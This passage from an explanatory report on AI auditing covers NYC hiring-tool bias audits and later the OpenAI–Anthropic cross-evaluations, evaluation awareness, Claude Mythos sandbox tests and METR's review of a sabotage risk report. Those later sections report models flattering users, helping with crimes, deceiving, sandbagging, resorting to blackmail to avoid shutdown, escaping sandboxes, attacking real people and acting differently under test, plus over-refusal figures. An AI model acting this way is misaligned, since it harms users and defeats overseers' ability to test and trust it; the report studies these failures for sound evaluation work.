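These numbers support the view that AI policies are mostly presentation. Writing a principle takes little effort, while testing a system takes time and may delay a product. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45% of respondents named pressure to release products quickly as the main barrier to governance, as did 56% of technical leaders. AuditBoard found that most organisations had concentrated on drafting policies, developing principles and promoting them internally. Only 28% kept logs of how people used AI, although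 45% reported monitoring that use. Some organisations therefore reported monitoring AI use without logging it, which suggests that their monitoring was very light or that they overstated it. Without logs, the bank's auditor would struggle to find out what the phone service told a customer last month.

The best evidence that policies change decisions comes from individual products. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) describes how the company made its speech-to-text technology fairer. Microsoft had to rethink how to collect recordings from different communities respectfully, and it learned to bring in experts early to explain why performance varied. However, Microsoft presented the standard as a record of the approach it had already followed. The work on speech shaped the policy, so it can't show that the policy caused the improvement. Later teams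 can still use the policy to avoid relearning these lessons.

Microsoft's controls on synthetic voices are more persuasive, because a company that limits what customers may do with a product risks losing sales. Its Custom Neural Voice product can produce speech that sounds almost identical to a real person's, and Microsoft restricted its use, as it did with facial recognition. However, this is Microsoft's own account, and it is more than four years old.

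Surveys also link good practice with good results. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees and found that those whose organisations regularly assessed their AI systems were three times as likely to report high value from generative AI. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both. A company can also get high value from AI without treating its customers fairly. In a US survey by PwC, 78% of executives whose companies were at the "strategic" stage of responsible AI called them very effective at defining and communicating their priorities, compared with 35% at the earlier "training" stage. These are self-ratings, and a company can communicate its priorities well without testing its AI systems.

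Policies probably change decisions at some companies and are only for show at many more. The clearest way to tell the difference would be to ask a company for a list of the releases its policy delayed, altered or stopped. Microsoft's standard requires teams to document their test results and any plans for dealing with missed targets, so an auditor with access to those files could compile that list. If the list were empty after the policy had been in force for several years, either every product met its targets the first time or the targets were too easy.

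## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Microsoft lets its product teams choose their own fairness measures and limits, but New York City has taken part of that choice away from employers that screen job applicants with software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for racial and sex bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

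### What the law requires

The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation about a person and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A program that decides who gets an interview can therefore be covered even if a manager makes the final choice.

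Before using such a tool, the employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary has to give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's results, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

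A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. An auditor needs no accreditation, and the employer can choose and pay the auditor. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

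### How to calculate the impact ratio

The rules are much more precise about the arithmetic. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates:

> Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. The four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool would have to select 40 women to reach 0.80. The guideline is a rule of thumb, so a ratio slightly above or below 0.80 doesn't establish whether the tool discriminates unlawfully.

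Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The auditor does not have to decide whether the tool is acceptable, so the exercise is closer to an outside evaluation than to an audit against criteria.

Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An example in the department's rules shows why the combinations matter. Women have a ratio of 0.979 and Native American or Alaska Native applicants have a ratio of 0.85, but Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of only 0.789. However, the tool selected seven of just 17 such women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

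Ratios based on small numbers are unstable, so the rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 women make up about 0.7%. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission. The rule is statistically sensible, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection. In the audit reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

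Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is good enough. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 of them might be men and four women. The ratio for interviews would then be 0.25, which the published audit would not show.

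### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't measure validity, which is whether a tool's choices relate to ability to do the job. Software that chose applicants by coin toss would select about half of every group and score close to 1.00. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024 and found that some used applicant scores produced by a random-number function. The rules allow artificial test data when an employer has too few real results, but random scores can't show how a tool treats real people.

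The required categories also leave out disability, age and pregnancy. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still get a perfect ratio if it selected men and women of all races at the same rate.

Missing information is a more common problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio is 0.90, and also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.27.

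Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the worst case is very unlikely, because the missing people would all have to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even at 28%, a published ratio of 0.85 is hard to trust if many applicants are missing.

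Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, provided they contribute any data they have. Pooling gives the auditor more applicants to count, but it can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. Overall, it selects 90 of 200 people of each sex, so the combined ratio is 1.00, although the ratio within each kind of job is 0.50. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that a Stanford study similarly found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

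Readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some results. Pooling data from several employers could explain the overlap without any wrongdoing, but a job applicant would learn little about how JetBlue itself uses the tool.

### How many employers published audits

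Wright and colleagues carried out the best-known study of compliance a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a hiring tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

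The students didn't submit applications, so they could have missed some documents, such as notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and companies that hire warehouse or shop workers may behave differently. But applicants would face the same difficulties as the students, who clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in searches that often failed.

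Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, for hundreds of hours over more than a year, but found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Of the 25 audit reports they found from 2023, they could match only 13 to a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool remains in use.

These numbers don't prove that employers disobeyed the law on a large scale. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply to it. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it is hiding or has published somewhere obscure. Some of these employers would be breaking the law and others would not, but an outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

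The uncertainty comes mainly from the rule about weight. Two employers could buy the same software and also consider a work sample and an interview. If the first gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, it needs an audit, but the second doesn't need one if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the rest. Neither applicants nor the city could see this difference from outside. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

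Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio on a public website could help someone sue for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer withdrew a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

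Selective publication would help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because each report in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios, so many audits will include a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

### The state's audit of the city

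In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. In one case, the city told the caller to complain to the employer.

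The Comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem. The Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it can't show how many others broke the law by not publishing one.

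Timko and Schmidt describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits and more technical help. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

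That refusal matters because the department is unlikely to get complaints from applicants who don't know that software rejected them. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement. The law's text lets the city go to court over any violation and doesn't require a complaint first. But it doesn't require employers to show the city how much weight they give a tool, which is what an investigator would most need to know.

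The department has become more assertive in 2026. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement under the new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff. The forecast covers the department's work as a whole, so hiring software may not be a priority. Still, the department now has a weaker excuse for relying on complaints, which it had blamed on limited resources.

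### What auditors said about the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts during the first months of the law's enforcement. Most liked the aim of the law but didn't think it had created an effective system of audits.

The calculation is easy, but auditors often struggled to get the data. The law puts the duty on employers, while the vendors that built the software often hold the records. Vendors worried about exposing trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements made it harder to share data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race and believed this made bias impossible. One client assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women. Some auditors guessed race or sex from people's names, which the interviewees said the rules prohibit.

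An auditor also pointed out that the rules gave almost no guidance on how to sample the data, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, but a reader of a published audit would struggle to tell whether anyone had.

They disagreed most about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some did the audit, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several combined these services. One auditor said that working closely with clients to improve their data made audits better. Others thought an independent auditor should give no advice, and two noted that a 2002 US law bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to companies they audit. The advisory work could pay better than the audits, which gives auditors an incentive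 to stay on good terms with clients. Arthur Andersen had the same incentive with Enron. Some employers had another department do the audit, although the city's definition of an auditor excludes anyone who works for the employer.

### The "audit washing" objection

Critics use the term "audit washing" for a narrow or weak audit that gives a product undeserved credibility. Local Law 144 makes audit washing easy because few people who read "independently audited for bias" will realise that the auditor may only have calculated ratios between different groups' selection rates.

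Gerchick and colleagues found one audit, based entirely on test data, that displayed its results on a dashboard where every light was green. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had reported a failure.

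Defenders of the law reply that somebody had to go first. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the law was like the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. There is good evidence for this view. The law created paying work for auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations that had carried out audits under it. Auditors developed methods as they did this work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria that cover a company's governance and risk assessment as well as the ratio. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the software their firm Eticas built for these audits and the problems they had with data and metrics. Researchers now also have a public dataset of results, which they used to find many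 of the faults described here.

The law may also have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants gained from this, because the people who replace the software may be more biased than it was, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

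Auditors and legislators can learn a great deal from a flawed law, as its defenders say, but that doesn't help an applicant who trusts a misleading claim today. The law could have produced the same methods and data without allowing such claims. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, and applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues want a public register of audits and clear rules for what an auditor may conclude. A simpler first step would be to forbid anyone to say that a tool has "passed" an audit that has no pass mark.

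## How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

New York's auditors mostly count decisions that hiring software has already made. A chatbot leaves no comparable record of whether it flattered or deceived anyone, so an auditor has to put it in situations where it might do so and observe its behaviour. In the summer of 2025, two rival frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models this way, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) described the exchange as the first of its kind.

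The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models were evaluations, not an audit. Each company used tests from its own safety work, neither set a pass mark, and OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. But an auditor checking a promise about a model's honesty would need the same kinds of test and would face the same difficulties.

### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its own tests on the same four for comparison. Newer models have superseded all six. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's latest pair in November 2026. The scores are a poor guide to what either company sells now, but developers still use the methods.

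OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which software developers use to build products on a model. It could also read the reasoning text that the models produced before answering, which gave it limited grey-box access. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, a category that includes input and output filters. This let the testers see how the model itself behaved, but customers would normally have used it with those safeguards on. An auditor of the hypothetical bank's chatbot would want to test it with and without such safeguards, because a chatbot that behaves well only when a filter is working has no other protection if the filter fails.

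OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, so each could gain from finding faults in the other's products, but each knew the other was examining its products too. Relations between them were not especially warm. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month, after OpenAI allegedly broke the terms of service by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. Unfamiliarity with each other's models was probably a bigger problem than hostility. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-based set-up that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models look worse than they were.

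### Flattery and misuse

Anthropic looked closely at sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, every model did this to some extent. In the most worrying cases, a model endorsed a simulated user's delusions, some of them paranoid. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often. Because they usually resisted at first, a test with only one question would have missed this behaviour.

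Anthropic also had simulated users ask for help with serious crimes, including terrorist attacks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or either Claude model. Secondhand accounts differ on how much persuasion this took. According to the summary, the models often needed very little, while heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* describes dialogues in which they needed a lot. The difference matters for judging the risk because far more people will ask once than will keep trying for an hour.

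Anthropic was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in all of them except OpenAI's o3, which did best in Anthropic's tests.

### Holding to instructions

Companies that build products on a model usually give the model standing instructions, called a system message, before customers use it. OpenAI tested whether users could get models to break these instructions. In one test, the system message contained a password that the model had to keep secret, and Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In another, users pressed the model over several turns to break a rule, and the two Claude models did slightly better than o3.

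The second result makes Claude look a little better than it should. People at OpenAI had written the user messages in those conversations to find weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and the company then replayed them to Claude. The messages may therefore have missed other weaknesses in Claude.

OpenAI also asked models to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away answers. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. This complicates the claim in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* that reasoning models resist manipulation while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 are susceptible. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from the developer, which OpenAI left out because Claude had no equivalent. When OpenAI restored it, GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 out of 1 and o3 above 0.98. Leaving it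 out made the comparison between companies fairer, but it also meant testing OpenAI's models without a protection that real products could use.

### Refusing or answering wrongly

The two companies came closest to contradicting each other over refusals. OpenAI had the models answer factual questions from memory, with web browsing switched off, and the Claude models refused up to 70% of them. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and got only a quarter of the rest right. OpenAI's o3 refused much less often. In a test about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also invented more facts.

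OpenAI took the Claude models' refusals as a sign that they recognised their own uncertainty. It agreed that a refusal is better than a wrong answer, but thought the refusals made the models less useful. For example, Opus 4 would not write a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century sculptor, while o3 wrote one that OpenAI presented as correct.

Neither approach is better in general. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so they differed mainly in how often they attempted an answer. The table illustrates the consequences with invented numbers. Each model gets 100 questions, earns one point for each right answer, and loses a fixed penalty for each wrong one.

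| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 0.5 | Score if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | −15 |
| Willing model | 10 | 45 | 45 | 22.5 | −45 |

The model that is more willing to answer is better for a pub quiz but worse for questions about medicine doses. An auditor can't choose between the two models without knowing what the company promised and who will use the product.

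Anthropic also measured refusals, but of requests rather than factual questions, and found that o3 was the more over-cautious model. It refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI's results suggest instead that Claude refused too much, but the two findings could both be right because they cover different kinds of refusal.

Developers still face a trade-off between helping with legitimate requests and refusing malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models tested, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

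### Deception

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to design 13 situations that tempt a model to deceive. The model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps using software tools. In one situation, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a restricted tool before it can get access to it, and then finds that using the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI checked whether the model misbehaved and whether it lied about this afterwards.

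OpenAI ran each situation 100 times and averaged the results. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on deceived more. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. But an average doesn't show how deception was spread across situations. A model that deceived in 65 of 100 runs of one situation and never in the other twelve would average 5%, the same as a model that deceived in five runs of every situation. The first model has one serious flaw that its developer might be able to find and fix. OpenAI therefore also reported how many situations produced no deception, how many produced it in less than 5% of runs, and how many in less than half.

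The reasoning text helped OpenAI understand some of these failures. o3 was typically explicit when it planned to lie. In one run it reasoned that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, so it planned which questions to get wrong. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even while misleading someone. An auditor who searched only for open admissions would catch o3 more often and might wrongly conclude that Opus 4 was more honest.

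In scenarios invented by Anthropic, all the models would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. A newer paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### From a rule to a failure rate

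An auditor could apply the procedure behind all these results to almost any ethics clause. For example, the bank might promise that its chatbot will correct customers who are wrong about a fee, even if they insist.

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a failure, and should put this in writing before testing starts. For example, the auditor must decide whether a chatbot that says "you may want to check the fee schedule" has corrected the customer. Even a reasonable rule can count good behaviour as a failure, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. A system message told models to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a friend having what looked like a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct advice. They all failed under the test's rule, though OpenAI rightly regarded this as good behaviour.

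Next, the auditor writes scenarios in which some customers are polite, some are angry, some repeat the mistake three times, and one says a staff member told them the transfer was free. The auditor runs each scenario many times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators commonly have another model grade the conversations, with written instructions on what to look for. OpenAI had some of its clearest trouble with this step. It asked each model 60 prohibited questions in about 20 versions each, and its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read a large number of the supposed failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading mistakes. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding his prejudice against certain tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and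 passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and told him to apply them equally to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure.

When a chatbot rarely fails, small grading errors can outnumber the real failures. Suppose a chatbot fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations, or 1%. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations would report 90 real failures and 198 false ones. The reported failure rate would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

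The auditor can correct for this by having people grade a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample gives an estimate of how often the grader catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, and then:

> True failure rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. The correction's accuracy depends on the sample, and a random sample of 500 conversations would contain only about five failures. The auditor would do better to also check many of the conversations that the grader flagged.

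The last step is to report the failure rate along with the number of conversations, the model versions tested and the grader's error rates. Without these, a reader can't tell a 1% rate from a 3% one.

### Automated auditors

Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand takes a long time, so developers now have models do that as well. Anthropic says Petri, a free tool it released, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* describes how the company's own automated auditor usually works. A person writes short seed instructions, such as an idea for a situation to explore. One model acts as the auditor and talks with the model being tested, and another acts as the judge and writes up what happened.

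In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic's investigating agent carried out 50 investigations of about 100 turns each on every model. Anthropic's audits have since grown. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a behavioural audit with 2,300 sessions and about 30 measures. As in 2025, Anthropic checks whether its models cooperate with misuse, refuse needlessly or mislead users.

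An open-ended investigator is good at finding problems that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't stay on one behaviour, and its results are hard to turn into a rate. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a more focused tool called Bloom. A researcher specifies one behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. The team published results for four behaviours across 16 models. Bloom is the more natural starting point for an auditor with a specific clause to check.

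Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own judgements. This is encouraging, but an auditor also needs the scores to be accurate, and a judge that rated every conversation two points too severely would still correlate perfectly with human ratings. Bloom could also reliably tell ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Telling a good model from a slightly worse one is presumably harder.

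Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score its 2025 tests, including its tests of Claude itself, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. Claude might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. An outside auditor could use judges from several developers and investigate where they disagree, although the judges may miss some of the same problems.

### What a clean result is worth

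Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent conversations and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. Higher rates would produce a clean run even less often, so statisticians give about 1% as the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound.

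If people use the chatbot a million times a day, a clean test that bounds the failure rate at 1% is compatible with anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three million conversations without a failure.

By the same arithmetic, the bank would need about 3,000 answers with none misleading to support its limit of one misleading answer in a thousand, but its fee test has only 2,000 questions.

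The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. If a model had never deceived anyone in OpenAI's 1,300 runs, dividing three by 1,300 would give an upper bound of 0.23%, but only for the 13 scenarios tested. If those were a random sample of all the scenarios that might lead a model to deceive, up to about 21% of such scenarios could still produce deception. Lowering that figure would require testing new scenarios.

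Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. If the bank's chatbot misled 40% of angry customers and nobody else, and 5% of customers were angry, it would mislead 2% of all customers, or 20,000 a day if a million people used it daily. An auditor who tested it with 300 polite questions would find no misleading answers and report an upper bound of 1%.

Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. OpenAI designed its situations to be difficult and warned that the results do not directly represent how often models misbehave in practice. A 5% deception rate in those 13 situations doesn't mean that a model deceives one user in 20. Such tests are better for finding possible failures or comparing two versions of a model than for estimating how many customers a failure will affect.

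### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI saw some signs of this in 2025. During the test with the restricted tool, Opus 4 reasoned that the situation "might be a test of decision-making under pressure". It may have been right, but this reasoning made its behaviour harder to interpret.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may mention this in its reasoning, or the recognition may show only in its internal activity. OpenAI asks more narrowly whether a model behaves better because it knows it is in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so an auditor needs to know both how often it notices and how much that changes what it does.

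In its published constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it. This is unusually hard to test, because an auditor has to compare how the model acts under test with how it acts when it believes nobody is checking. An obvious test shows only how the model acts under test.

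An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's belief that it is in a simulation can also be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

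Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. This seems right, because a model that misbehaves while suspecting a test could also misbehave outside one. Good behaviour under the same suspicion is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

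Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show how this makes a good result hard to interpret. Mythos 5.2 is a version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, which Anthropic offers to approved organisations for work such as cybersecurity. Anthropic placed it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also presents this as an improvement.

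Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models did that it suspected it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, reports a separate test in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suspicion alone could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. If Mythos 5.2 broke out in 39% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing, the same rate as Mythos 5, and never broke out when it suspected a test, it would score 3.1% if it suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios. The institute found a higher rate of suspicion, 96%.

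That explanation is still unlikely. The 96% comes from a different test and includes cases in which the model merely considered the possibility. Mythos 5 kept attacking when it believed its targets were simulated, so there is little reason to expect a closely related model to behave perfectly as soon as it suspects the same. Most of the improvement is probably real, but the published percentages can't show how much.

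Anthropic has tried to measure a model's awareness of being tested by examining its internal activity, which requires white-box access. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

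As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% would include a model that refuses to steal a password because it treats the situation as a possible trap, which would make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is. It might also include a model that behaves more recklessly because it treats the situation as unreal, which would make Mythos 5.2 look more dangerous than it is.

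Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. It also sets out judgements of this kind in risk reports that outsiders have begun to review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data for its risk categories and then decides largely on "vibes". The 3.1% figure can't be classed as a pass or a fail without a limit set in advance.

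Anthropic could make the figure more useful by reporting it separately for scenarios in which the model showed signs of recognising a test and those in which it did not. If the model broke out in 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, readers would have good reason to worry about how it behaves in ordinary use. Similar rates would be more reassuring, provided the second group was large enough. With signs of recognition in 96% of scenarios, a thousand scenarios would leave only 40 in the second group, and even if the model never broke out in those, its true rate could still be about 7%.

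## Outside review of Anthropic's risk report, and proposed levels of assurance

In an October 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic came closer to trying to prove that they were safe enough to use. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had tried to prove this when they tested each other's models. Anthropic asked METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, to check the report's argument.

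### What METR checked

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. This meant the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its own safety policy might later impose, so METR, which reviewed the report, had no law or outside standard that defined "very low". METR judged whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning held up, and whether its conclusion was right.

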